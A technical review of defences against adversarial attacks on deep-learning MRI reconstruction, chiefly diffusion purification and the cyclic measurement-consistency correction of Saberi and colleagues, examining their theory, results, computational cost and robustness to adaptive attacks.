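A change of 0.002 at every pixel of a 320 × 320 image has a norm of 0.64. After noise with σ = 0.24 is added to one of the two images, an ideal observer who knew both originals could still tell which one had received it about 91% of the time. For a given σ, this accuracy depends only on the norm of the difference, so it is nearly the same for a real 10-pixel lesion with a contrast of 0.2 (norm 0.63). Adding noise therefore hides the lesion about as much as the perturbation, and only what the diffusion model has learned about realistic images can separate the two.

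### Whether purification is training-free

The full method is a hybrid, because Alkhouri and colleagues also fine-tune MoDL on purified images. In the first version, they used 300 images that they had attacked and then purified. In the longer version, they used 3,000 images and added random noise before purification instead of an attack.

Fine-tuning helps because MoDL's original training didn't prepare it for purified images, which are no longer zero-filled because the diffusion model has filled in the skipped frequencies. In the longer version, the purified image replaces z<sub>Ω</sub> in MoDL's data-consistency formula. With one coil and the paper's setting of λ = 1, the formula would add the purified value to the denoiser's value at each skipped frequency, giving about twice the correct result. The mismatch was less extreme in the paper's scans, which had 15 coils.

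These are the PSNR scores in decibels for the longer version's knee test. Auto-PGD is a stronger form of PGD that uses momentum:

| Defence | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.74 | 24.78 | 24.28 |
| Randomised smoothing | 32.62 | 26.40 | 25.79 |
| Adversarial training | 32.22 | 30.40 | 29.72 |
| Purification with fine-tuning | 33.55 | 33.25 | 33.20 |

With purification and fine-tuning, reconstructions of attacked scans scored higher than ordinary MoDL's reconstructions of clean scans. The diffusion model is therefore probably improving the reconstruction as well as removing the attack, though the fine-tuning may also have helped. Without fine-tuning, purification scored only slightly higher than adversarial training under PGD attack. That version is training-free, but Alkhouri and colleagues don't report its performance on clean scans.

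The first version of the paper on this method assumes that the attacker has no access to the diffusion model. The longer version includes an attack that follows gradients through both the diffusion model and MoDL. This attack lowered PSNR slightly more than an attack on MoDL alone. Saberi and colleagues' statement that nobody tested the method against adaptive attacks is therefore true only of the first version.

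### Whether the diffusion model could invent features

With a single coil, the measurement constraint affects only the acquired lines. The diffusion model fills in the rest from patterns it learned in training, so it could add a plausible feature that the patient doesn't have. Using several coils constrains the model more, but not completely. The constraint also pulls the image towards the attacked data, since the clean data are unavailable. Han et al. found that diffusion models used for MRI reconstruction can also be unstable.

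Alkhouri and colleagues purified brain scans with a diffusion model trained only on knees, and the full method still gained 7.56 dB under PGD and 0.77 dB on clean scans. This is some evidence that the model wasn't filling in knee anatomy, which should have lowered the scores. But they had fine-tuned MoDL on brain scans, which may have corrected some of the diffusion model's mistakes. They also report only whole-image scores and example images, and a small false feature hardly affects such scores.

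A tester could purify the same scan many times with different random noise. A feature that appears in only some of the results can't be well supported by the data, but even a feature that appears in all of them could be false if the diffusion model is consistently biased towards producing it. The tester would therefore also need scans with a known reference and annotated lesions.

### Purification under a stronger attack

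Saberi and colleagues built their own version of the purification method and tested it on knee scans with random undersampling at R = 4. Before running MoDL, they simulated a scan of the purified image, so that the network again received a zero-filled image. They attacked with ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.01:

| Defence | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.01 | 0.415 |
| Purification only | 19.55 | 0.585 |
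| Purification with fine-tuning | 20.14 | 0.590 |
| Cyclic method | 30.88 | 0.820 |

Fine-tuning added only 0.6 dB here, so purification alone accounts for most of the gain. However, neither version produced a usable image on average.

Saberi and colleagues argue that they reproduced the method faithfully because PSNR rose by 34%, the same percentage that Alkhouri and colleagues obtained on knees. But PSNR is logarithmic, so equal percentage increases can correspond to different reductions in error. Saberi and colleagues gained 5.1 dB and Alkhouri and colleagues gained 8.5 dB, so purification reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3.3 in the reproduction and 7 in the original.

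The stronger attack may explain the difference. Its budget was nominally five times as large, yet Saberi and colleagues used the same 150 noise levels that Alkhouri and colleagues had chosen for weaker perturbations. More noise might have removed more of the attack, but also more of the anatomy. Better tuning would have to recover almost 11 dB to match the cyclic method, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

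### Test-time training

Test-time training updates the network's weights separately for each scan. Because the patient has no fully sampled reference, the software can hide some of the acquired lines, reconstruct an image from the others and adjust the weights until the image predicts the hidden lines well. It then reconstructs the scan with the adjusted network.

Updating the reconstruction network's weights for each patient needs no new training set, but it isn't training-free in the sense used here, because the network changes. If a hospital has tested one set of weights on thousands of scans, those results don't automatically apply to the updated weights. The hospital would also have to validate the updating procedure, including how it behaves when the k-space lines it learns from are perturbed. The cyclic method also runs an optimisation for every scan, but it adjusts the input and keeps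 the weights fixed.

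## Correcting the input by cyclic measurement consistency

Filters and purifiers change the input to look more like a clean one. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction* (Saberi, Zhang and Akcakaya, 2025) instead tests whether two reconstructions by the same network agree. The method simulates a new scan of the reconstructed image, reconstructs that scan and compares the result with the original measurements. A clean scan should pass this test, called cyclic measurement consistency, and an attacked one should fail. The method then adjusts the attacked input until it passes.

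The method needs no second network and no training data. Saberi and colleagues presented a version at ICML 2026 that focuses on correcting attacks rather than detecting them. Earlier researchers used the same kind of cycle to calibrate parallel imaging, train reconstruction networks and estimate their uncertainty.

### Why the damage falls on skipped lines

MoDL ends with a data-consistency step, which pulls the acquired lines towards the measurements. The perturbation changes those measurements only slightly, so the acquired lines stay close to their clean values. No measurements constrain the skipped lines, so if an attack badly damages the image, most of the damage should be on those lines.

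With a single coil, MoDL's formula shows how uneven the damage can be. Let w be the attack's change to an acquired sample and δ the change it causes in the denoiser's output at the same location. The final value there changes by

$$\frac{w + \lambda\delta}{1+\lambda}$$

At a skipped location, the final value changes by the full δ. With λ = 0.1, w = 0.1 and δ = 4, the acquired sample changes by 0.45, while the value at a skipped location changes by 4. With several coils, this difference is less pronounced because the sensitivity maps link neighbouring lines.

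The formula also shows that MoDL doesn't reproduce the measurements exactly. *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems* (2020) measured this mismatch in MoDL's reconstructions of 12-coil brain scans. Enforcing consistency afterwards improved the images significantly. Even without an attack, the reconstruction therefore has some error on the acquired lines, and a test for attacks has to allow for it.

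The argument doesn't apply to a network without data-consistency steps, such as an ordinary U-Net. An attack on a U-Net can damage both acquired and skipped lines, and Saberi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't naturally extend to such networks.

### Three new sampling patterns

To expose the damage, the second reconstruction has to use the skipped lines as its data. In the main tests, the scanner acquires every fourth line plus 24 central calibration lines. Shifting the outer lines by one, two or three positions gives three new patterns:

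| Pattern | Lines outside the centre | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | 0, 4, 8, … | Scanner |
| Δ<sub>1</sub> | 1, 5, 9, … | Simulated from the reconstruction |
| Δ<sub>2</sub> | 2, 6, 10, … | Simulated from the reconstruction |
| Δ<sub>3</sub> | 3, 7, 11, … | Simulated from the reconstruction |

All four patterns keep the central lines. On a grid of 320 lines, each pattern has 98 lines, including 74 outside the centre that appear in no other pattern. The scanner therefore skipped about three quarters of the lines in each simulated scan. The three new patterns together include every skipped line. For an acceleration rate R, this construction gives R − 1 new patterns.

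The new patterns keep the same acceleration rate and central block, because a very different pattern could make the second reconstruction poor even for a clean scan. Saberi and colleagues also add a little random noise to the simulated data so that its noise level resembles a real scan's.

In an example with invented numbers, a clean scan has an acquired sample of 10 and a nearby skipped sample that should be 5. An attack changes the acquired sample to 10.1, and the network then reconstructs the skipped one as 9. The image still agrees with the measurement of 10.1, so comparing it with the acquired data does not reveal the error. The second reconstruction estimates the acquired sample from the 9 and might return 14, which is 3.9 away from the measurement. Without the attack, it would start from 5 and return something like 10.2, which is 0.2 away from the measured 10.

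### The detection score

The detector calculates two errors on the acquired lines, one after each reconstruction. Let x̃<sub>Ω</sub> be the first reconstruction and x̃<sub>Δ</sub> the second:

$$\zeta_1 = \frac{\|y_\Omega - E_\Omega\tilde{x}_\Omega\|_2}{\|y_\Omega\|_2}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \frac{\|y_\Omega - E_\Omega\tilde{x}_\Delta\|_2}{\|y_\Omega\|_2}$$

The detection score is ζ<sub>2</sub> − ζ<sub>1</sub>. Subtracting the first error allows for scans that fit their measurements poorly for ordinary reasons, such as noise. The numbers in this table are invented:

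| Scan | First-pass error | Second-pass error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, little noise | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Clean, noisy | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Attacked, little noise | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.07 on the score flags only the attacked scan. Any threshold on the second-pass error alone that flags the attacked scan would also flag the noisy clean scan, which has the largest error.

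The threshold depends on the dataset, since anatomy, coils and noise all affect how well the second reconstruction matches the first. A hospital would have to set the threshold using clean scans from its own scanner and protocol. In the tests by Saberi and colleagues, attacked and clean scans had clearly different scores, and doubling the attack budget to 0.02 separated them further.

Buğday and colleagues were much less successful at detecting attacks by comparing a network's image with a total-variation reconstruction. The cyclic test compares two outputs of the same network, so differences in texture between two methods don't hide the attack. This may explain why it separates attacked from clean inputs better, though the two groups used different networks and attacks.

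Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms if harmful disturbances are rare. Suppose one scan in 10,000 is affected, and the detector flags every affected scan and 1% of clean ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Discarding every flagged scan would be wasteful, so it makes more sense to use the alarm to decide which scans to correct.

### The correction algorithm

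The clean input lies within the attack's budget ε of the attacked one, so the method searches that region. Write z<sub>p</sub> for the attacked zero-filled image and r′ for the correction. The corrected input, converted to k-space, and its reconstruction are

$$\tilde{y}_\Omega = E_\Omega(E_\Omega^H E_\Omega)^{-1}(z_p + r'), \qquad \tilde{x}_\Omega = f(z_p + r',\, E_\Omega;\, \theta)$$

The conversion is the one that turns an image perturbation into a k-space one. The search then solves

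$$\min_{\|r'\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_\Delta\Big[\big\|\tilde{y}_\Omega - E_\Omega\, f\big(E_\Delta^H(E_\Delta\tilde{x}_\Omega + \tilde{n}),\, E_\Delta;\, \theta\big)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here ñ is the added noise and 𝔼<sub>Δ</sub> is the average over the new sampling patterns. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the attacked zero-filled image.
2. Reconstruct it with the original pattern, Ω.
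3. Simulate a scan of the result with one of the new patterns and add the noise.
4. Reconstruct the simulated scan with the same network.
5. Simulate the acquired lines of this second image and measure their distance from the corrected input's k-space data.
6. Do the same for the other new patterns and average the distances.
7. Backpropagate through both reconstructions to find how the average depends on each input value.
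8. Move every input value by a fixed step α against the sign of its gradient.
9. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε and return to step 2, stopping when the average no longer falls.

The network then reconstructs the corrected input in the usual way. Saberi and colleagues call the search reverse PGD because it uses the steps of the attack to lower a loss rather than raise one. The algorithm generates the random noise once and reuses it, so that new noise doesn't change the loss between iterations.

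The budget ε matters because the search compares the second reconstruction with the corrected data rather than the original data, so any input that the network handles consistently gives a low loss, even another patient's data. Limiting the correction to ε keeps the input close to this patient's scan. In the main tests, the defender knows the attack's ε, but Saberi and colleagues also tested a blind version that estimates it.

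Adding a third reconstruction to the cycle made the results worse. Each extra stage relies on data simulated from an earlier reconstruction, so errors accumulate and the search becomes harder. The longer cycle also takes more time, because three new patterns can form six ordered pairs of different patterns, compared with three choices of a single pattern.

### What a consistent image can hide

Passing the cyclic test doesn't prove that an image is correct. Suppose SENSE is used with several coils that determine the image uniquely under every sampling pattern, and the simulated data contain no added noise. SENSE then recovers the first image exactly from any simulated scan of it. The cyclic loss is therefore zero even if SENSE has greatly amplified a perturbation, and the correction leaves the input unchanged.

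The same problem can arise when two realistic images have nearly identical measurements. Suppose one shows an intact ligament and the other a torn one, and the network reconstructs both correctly under all four patterns. If an attack changes the data for the intact ligament into the data for the torn one, the network reconstructs a torn ligament. This image passes the test because the scan simulated from it contains the tear, so the second reconstruction shows the tear too.

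The method can therefore detect damage only if the network fails to reproduce it from new data. Ordinary attacks that maximise the squared error often cause severe artefacts, which a second reconstruction probably doesn't reproduce well. A small, plausible false feature would be harder to detect. The attack by Buğday and colleagues that tries to insert a line would be a useful test, especially with a real tear as its target, but Saberi and colleagues measure success mainly by whole-image scores.

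### Testing the theorem behind the method

Theorem 3.1 in the paper is meant to prove that the acquired lines stay close to their clean values under attack. Let x and x̃ be the clean and attacked reconstructions, w the perturbation in k-space and K the number of unrolled steps. The bound is

$$\|E_\Omega(\tilde{x} - x)\|_2 \le \Big(\beta\,\frac{1-a^K}{1-a} + a^K\Big)\|w\|_2$$

At each step, β limits how much of the perturbation enters, and *a* limits how much of the previous error carries over. With β = 1 and ten steps, the error is at most twice the perturbation when *a* = 0.5, but the limit rises to 2,047 times the perturbation when *a* = 2, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

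In practice, a is probably well above 1. It contains the factor m/(s² + λ), where m is the largest factor by which the denoiser can multiply the difference between two images, and s is the strength of the most weakly recorded direction. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, this factor is about 9m, so keeping a below 1 would require m < 0.11. A denoiser with such a small m would shrink the difference between any two images to about a ninth of its size or less, which would erase most real detail.

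Even a tight bound on the acquired lines would say nothing directly about the skipped ones. Saberi and colleagues scale the sensitivity maps so that the squared errors on the two sets of lines add up to the squared error of the image:

$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2 = \|E_\Omega(\tilde{x} - x)\|_2^2 + \|E_{\Omega^C}(\tilde{x} - x)\|_2^2$$

Here Ω<sup>C</sup> is the set of skipped lines. If the image error is 10 and the error on the acquired lines is at most 1, the error on the skipped lines must be at least 9.9. If the image error is 1, we can't tell from the bound which lines contain the error. The theorem therefore implies an error on the skipped lines only when we already know that the image error is large.

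The proof also has a more serious problem. It relies on Corollary D.2, which states that

$$\|E_{\Omega^C}\|_2 < \frac{n_c\,\zeta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where n<sub>c</sub> is the number of coils and N the size of the image. Here ζ, which is unrelated to the detection errors, is a limit on the high-frequency energy in each sensitivity map. With one coil, the map is 1 everywhere and has no high-frequency energy, so ζ can be as small as we like. The corollary then says that the norm of the skipped-line operator is practically 0. But an image made of a single wave at a skipped frequency passes through that operator at full strength, so the norm is exactly 1.

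The proof uses the corollary to limit the whole image's error by the error on the acquired lines:

$$\|x\|_2 \le \frac{\|E_\Omega x\|_2}{\sqrt{1 - \|E_{\Omega^C}\|_2^2}}$$

If the norm in the denominator were nearly 0, an image error that barely affected the acquired lines would have to be small everywhere, which would rule out the attacks the method is designed to correct.

Lemma D.1, which the proof also needs, fails for some multi-coil scans. According to the lemma, smooth sensitivity maps cause almost no overlap between acquired and skipped lines, as measured by the norm of E<sub>Ω</sub>E<sub>Ω<sup>C</sup></sub><sup>H</sup>. One counterexample has two coils with sensitivities cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N), where x is now the position along an axis of N pixels. Each map contains only the lowest non-zero frequency, so ζ can again be arbitrarily small. However, the squared cosine contains a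 wave of twice that frequency. This wave links acquired line 100 to skipped line 102 with a strength of 1/4, and parallel imaging depends on such links.

The printed proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem. The premise can still be true, and the single-coil formula above supports it without using either result. Saberi and colleagues also tested the premise directly by comparing the clean and attacked reconstructions of every knee slice in the test set, separately on the acquired and skipped lines. The error was extremely large on the skipped lines and comparatively negligible on the acquired ones.

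Both errors are relative to the norm of the clean acquired data, so a smaller denominator doesn't explain the difference. The 320-line grid has about 2.3 times as many skipped lines as acquired ones, but if the squared error were the same on every line, this would make the norm of the skipped-line error only about 1.5 times as large. The measurements are therefore good evidence that these attacks on this network mainly damage the skipped lines. They don't show that every attack does so, or that every network with data-consistency steps behaves the same way.

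### Results on attacked scans

The main tests use fastMRI scans at R = 4, with 15 coils for knees and 20 for brains. Saberi and colleagues averaged the scores over all test slices under their main PGD attack. The denoiser in their modified MoDL is larger than the original's and has 15 residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers whose output is added to their input).

| Defence | Knee PSNR (dB) | Knee SSIM | Brain PSNR (dB) | Brain SSIM |
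|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.22 | 0.79 | 29.67 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 33.99 | 0.92 | 34.03 | 0.91 |
| Cyclic method with MoDL | 35.14 | 0.92 | 36.41 | 0.95 |
| Cyclic method with SMUG | 34.85 | 0.92 | 34.67 | 0.92 |
| Cyclic method with adversarial training | 36.57 | 0.94 | 35.63 | 0.94 |

Without a defence, the attacked knee images scored 16.30 dB, so the cyclic method reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly 75. Its squared error was also lower than that of adversarial training, by about 23% on knees and 42% on brains. In the example images, adversarial training removed the artefacts but blurred the anatomy, while the cyclic method kept it sharp.

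The comparison with adversarial training is not quite fair. An attack on a retrained network has full access to the defence, because the defence is the network's weights. The main attack on the cyclic method uses only MoDL's gradients and leaves out the correction step. Saberi and colleagues address this with separate adaptive attacks, which are a better basis for ranking the two defences.

The knee ranking also changed between versions of the paper. The cyclic method with MoDL scored 33.23 dB in the early version, below adversarial training, and 35.14 dB in the later one, while the scores for SMUG and adversarial training stayed the same. The increase of almost 2 dB is larger than the final lead of 1.15 dB, so the lead on knees could depend on tuning. The score for the combination with adversarial training also rose, from 36.17 to 36.57 dB, although one appendix of the later version still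 has the old figure.

The cyclic method had a clearer advantage on the brain data, where it also worked better on ordinary MoDL than on either retrained network. Saberi and colleagues explain that the correction can at best restore the network's quality on clean data, so it does not remove any blur that retraining has introduced. They found a similar limit with a MoDL trained for just one pass through the data, which reached only 30.19 dB on attacked knee images after correction.

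### The missing clean baseline

To know how much of the damage the method repairs, we need MoDL's score on the same scans without an attack, which Saberi and colleagues don't report. If the correction really can't exceed the underlying network's clean performance, the corrected scores are a lower limit on that performance. On knees, the adversarially trained network's clean score would then be at least 36.57 dB.

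Adversarial training usually lowers the clean score, so ordinary MoDL should score even higher on clean knees. If so, the correction left MoDL at least 1.4 dB below its clean score. If adversarial training didn't lower the clean knee score here, the main argument for avoiding it would be weaker.

If the correction restores near-clean performance, it should help more when training better preserves performance on clean images. Another result from Saberi and colleagues fits this idea. They also tried adversarial training that gives clean and attacked images equal weight. Alone, this scored 33.61 dB on attacked knees, slightly less than training only on attacked images. With the cyclic correction, it scored 36.91 dB, higher than any combination in the main table.

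On brain images, MoDL with the correction scored 36.41 dB after a PGD attack and 36.24 dB after the much weaker FGSM attack. Since the weaker attack didn't lead to a better score, most of the remaining error is probably error the network would make even without an attack. The corrected score may therefore be close to the score on unattacked brain images, but only a test on those images could confirm this.

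### Behaviour on clean scans

A hospital that doesn't know which scans are affected may run the correction on all of them. Saberi and colleagues expect this to be harmless because a clean scan already has a cyclic loss close to zero. In their examples, the search effectively converged after one iteration and the image kept its quality. They show these results as pictures rather than average scores, so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

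A signed search step moves every input value by α, even where the gradient is tiny. With α = 0.002, the first step is as large as the strongest perturbation allowed in the main tests by Alkhouri and colleagues, although here the step aims to improve consistency. To avoid changes this large when they are unnecessary, the software could keep the original input unless the loss falls by a clear margin.

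The correction may be more likely to remove rare anatomy than ordinary anatomy. If the network reconstructs an unusual detail differently under different sampling patterns, the detail raises the cyclic loss just as an attack does. The correction might then remove it, if the necessary change fits within the budget. With 98 of 320 lines acquired, a one-pixel detail keeps about 31% of its intensity in the zero-filled image, so a budget of 0.01 is enough to erase a real one-pixel detail fainter than about 3% of the intensity range.

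A clean test should therefore report the worst slices as well as the average, and the error inside annotated lesions before and after correction.

### Time and memory

The correction takes 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, which is about 170 times as long and 30 times as much memory as a network with adversarial training needs (0.04 minutes and 0.7 GB). If these figures are for one slice, a knee scan with 35 slices would take about four hours on one processor, instead of a minute and a half. Several processors could divide the slices, but a radiologist would still wait much longer than for an ordinary reconstruction.

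Repeating the cycle takes most of the time. With three new patterns, each iteration needs at least four reconstructions, one of the corrected input and three of simulated scans, followed by backpropagation through all of them. The search averaged between 100 and 119 iterations in the adaptive tests. At 100 iterations, 6.78 minutes is about four seconds per iteration.

Backpropagation uses most of the memory because it needs the intermediate results of both reconstructions, including those from ten conjugate gradient iterations in every unrolled step. The 21.3 GB nearly fills a 24 GB graphics card. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them would save memory but take more time.

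Clean scans should be much quicker if the search stops after one iteration. At four seconds per iteration, 35 clean slices would take a little over two minutes. The hospital could also run the detector first and correct only the flagged slices. That would keep the average delay short, but the hospital would still need a processor with enough memory for the occasional full correction.

Avoiding retraining saves computation only if full corrections are rare. Suppose ordinary training takes one day and adversarial training with 20 PGD steps takes 21 days. Correcting about 4,300 slices, or some 120 knee scans, would take as long as the extra 20 days of training. A busy hospital that fully corrected every scan could reach that number within weeks, and a manufacturer could retrain the network once for all its customers.

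## Testing the defence against informed attackers and new conditions

The main attacks on the cyclic method used only MoDL's gradients, as if the attacker didn't know that a correction would follow. An informed attacker can look for a perturbation that survives the correction. Many defences for image classifiers stopped ordinary attacks but later failed against attacks designed for them.

### Why defences often look stronger than they are

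PGD needs a gradient that points towards more damage. A defence can spoil the gradient without making the network any more stable, so the attack fails even though damaging perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens and how an attacker can respond:

| Problem | Typical cause | Attacker's response |
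|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative | Run the real defence forwards, but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random noise in the defence | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of repeated network runs | Search over different variables, such as inputs that the defence leaves unchanged |

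Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a troublesome step in the defence with a differentiable substitute when calculating gradients. If the step is a filter that hardly changes the image, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

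By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In that paper, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defences they studied, using only well-known techniques. Some developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others had maximised a loss that didn't measure the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly might not have revealed that the defence could be broken.

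The closest precedent for the cyclic method is in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which retested nine classifier defences that run an iterative computation for every image. Seven of these defences alter the input. All nine were less robust than originally reported. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7% for one defence, which cleaned images with a generative model, and from 51.0% to 3.7% for another. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier slightly easier to attack.

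In one of these cases, the original test of the defended classifier used images produced by attacking the undefended one. The attack software returned the clean image whenever it failed to fool the undefended classifier, so most of the test images were clean. When Croce and colleagues used the strongest perturbation found for every image, the defended classifier's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the undefended classifier's 53.9%.

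Buğday and colleagues didn't train a detector for their own MRI attack because they expected attackers to adapt to it, and they cite this history in support. The history is also a good reason to examine closely the adaptive test that the cyclic method's developers ran on their own defence. It doesn't show that the cyclic method will fail too, because the earlier defences protected classifiers and most had no physical model to check against.

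### The adaptive test on 75 knee slices

Saberi and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary attack:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega + r),\, f(z_\Omega)\big) + \mu\, g_T(z_\Omega + r)$$

The first term is the damage to MoDL's image without correction. In the second, g<sub>T</sub> is the cyclic loss after T correction steps, and μ sets its weight. The attack therefore searches for a perturbation that damages the image and keeps the cyclic loss high even after correction.

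To compute the gradient, they write out T steps of the correction as one long computation and backpropagate through it. They also give the attacker the exact noise that the correction adds to its simulated scans, so randomness can't hide the gradient. These are the PSNR scores in decibels:

| Attack | MoDL, no correction | Correction stopped after T steps | Correction run to convergence | Average steps to convergence |
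|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.16 | not reported | 34.69 | not reported |
| Adaptive, T = 10 | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 | 119 |
| Adaptive, T = 25 | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 | 111 |
| Adaptive, T = 50 | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 | 105 |
| Adaptive, T = 100 | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 | 100 |

When the correction runs to convergence, the strongest adaptive attack lowers the score by only 0.68 dB, which is about 17% more squared error. At T = 100, the attacker models about as many steps as the correction takes, so the small drop isn't simply due to the attacker planning for a much shorter defence.

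Stopping the correction after 10 steps leaves the score at 29.47 dB. This matters to hospitals that want to save time, because 10 steps would take about 40 seconds instead of nearly seven minutes. We can't tell how much of the loss comes from the adaptive attack. A correction that normally needs about 100 steps may do badly after 10 against any attack, and Saberi and colleagues don't report the score for an ordinary attack followed by 10 steps.

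The test used 75 slices because the adaptive attack is so slow. Each PGD step at T = 100 runs the whole correction, which takes nearly seven minutes. Ten PGD steps on each of 75 slices would take about three and a half days, not counting the extra backpropagation. The paper doesn't report how many PGD steps the adaptive attack took. Several of its other attacks took five or ten, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. A slow defence can therefore look robust partly because testing it properly takes so long.

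### What the gradient checks can rule out

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients:

1. One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
2. Attacks without access to the gradient do more damage than attacks with it.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
4. Random search finds damaging perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
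5. A larger budget doesn't increase the damage.

Saberi and colleagues checked for signs 1 and 5, at T = 10 and T = 25. These are the PSNR scores after a full correction:

| T | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.17 | 34.34 | 33.11 |
| 25 | 35.01 | 34.16 | 32.77 |

PGD does more damage than one-step FGSM, and doubling the budget increases the damage further, so two of the five signs of gradient obfuscation are absent. The researchers take this as confirmation that their gradients work, but they did not check the other three signs or the longer attacks at T = 50 and T = 100, where the chain of computation is longest. Even passing all five checks wouldn't settle the matter. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case of obfuscation.

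At the doubled budget, knowing about the defence seems to have given the attacker almost no advantage. On the full knee test set, doubling the ordinary attack's budget lowered the corrected score by 1.89 dB. If the 75 slices lose the same amount, the ordinary attack would leave them at about 32.8 dB, close to the 33.11 and 32.77 dB measured after the adaptive attacks.

One possible reason is that each correction step moves every input value up or down by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of a gradient. A very small change to the attacker's perturbation almost never flips a sign, so the correction stays the same and its derivative is zero. Backpropagating through 100 such steps therefore gives the same result as treating the correction as a fixed image. The clipping step doesn't change this, because its limits move with the attacked input.

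The attacker therefore gets the gradient of the loss at the corrected input, but no information about how to steer the correction towards a worse result. Saberi and colleagues say that they avoid obfuscation by using the exact gradient, but with signed steps the exact gradient causes the problem. It equals the gradient BPDA gives when it skips the correction, and Croce and colleagues warn that this shortcut can be weak against defences with many iterations.

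This reasoning is based on the algorithm as printed and wouldn't apply if the version under attack used smoother steps, which the paper doesn't mention. Anyone with the released code could check this, then repeat the attack with a smooth function in place of the sign function when computing gradients. A gradient-free search would also be a useful test.

### Why a high remaining loss is a poor target

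A better gradient wouldn't fix the attack's other weakness, which is the quantity it maximises. A radiologist sees the image after the correction, and neither term measures the error in that image. The invented numbers below compare two perturbations at μ = 5, the weight that Saberi and colleagues used:

| Perturbation | Error before correction | Remaining cyclic loss | Attack's score | Error after correction |
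|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4 |

The attack selects A, although B leaves four times the error in the final image. In B, the correction finds a consistent input that gives the wrong image. The attack avoids such cases because it is designed to favour a high remaining loss, and in these cases the remaining loss is low.

The second term also has a low ceiling. The clean input always lies within the correction's reach, because the correction can undo any perturbation within the budget by choosing r′ = −r. Write C(z) for the cyclic loss of an input z. A perfect correction finds the lowest loss within reach, so for any perturbation

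$$\min_{\|r'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} C(z_\Omega + r + r') \;\le\; C(z_\Omega)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the clean scan, which Saberi and colleagues say is close to zero. The attacker could therefore hardly raise the second term if the correction were perfect, so in practice a high second term mainly shows that the correction's search is incomplete. This fits the results, since the attack looks most effective when the correction stops after 10 steps.

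They did choose the weight μ by comparing scores after the correction, which is the right measure. But the five weights they tried gave scores between 34.34 and 34.66 dB at T = 10 and between 34.16 and 34.47 dB at T = 25, and choosing the best of them can't make up for an objective that points in the wrong direction.

A more direct attack would maximise the error of the corrected image:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega + r + r'_T(r)),\, f(z_\Omega)\big)$$

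Here r′<sub>T</sub>(r) is the correction that the defence finds in T steps when the perturbation is r. This attack needs about the same computation as the published one and has no extra loss term to balance. It also follows the advice of Tramèr and colleagues to attack the full defence, avoid unnecessary loss terms and use a loss whose increase always means a stronger attack. Saberi and colleagues don't report this test, so the 0.68 dB drop is only a lower limit on the damage an informed attacker could do.

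### A wrong image that passes the cycle

Saberi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the defence should hold. They say that an attack can fool the correction only if the image satisfies the cyclic check, and that satisfying the check means the skipped lines are good. The second claim doesn't follow, because both reconstructions can contain the same false feature, as in the earlier ligament example.

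The check limits which errors can pass. If the second reconstruction matches the first and also fits the slightly altered measurements, the false part of the image can have only a small effect on the acquired lines. A large error must therefore lie close to the kernel of the forward operator. This leaves open whether such an error can look like anatomy and stay within the budget.

A single-coil example shows that the budget leaves some room. It uses the sampling pattern from the main tests, which is every fourth k-space line plus 24 central lines on a grid of 320. If the image gains a bright stripe one pixel wide and an equally dark one 80 pixels away, a quarter of the image's width, their contributions cancel exactly on every fourth k-space line. Only the extra central lines record the stripes, so each has about 24/320 = 7.5% of its true contrast in the zero-filled image.

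A budget of 0.01 therefore allows a contrast of about 0.01/0.075 = 0.13, or 13% of the full intensity range. A radiologist could easily see a line that strong. A single bright line without its dark partner could have a contrast of only about 3%, because the regularly spaced k-space lines would record it too.

If the network reconstructs the pair accurately under all four sampling patterns, the altered scan passes the cyclic check, so there is no basis for correcting it.

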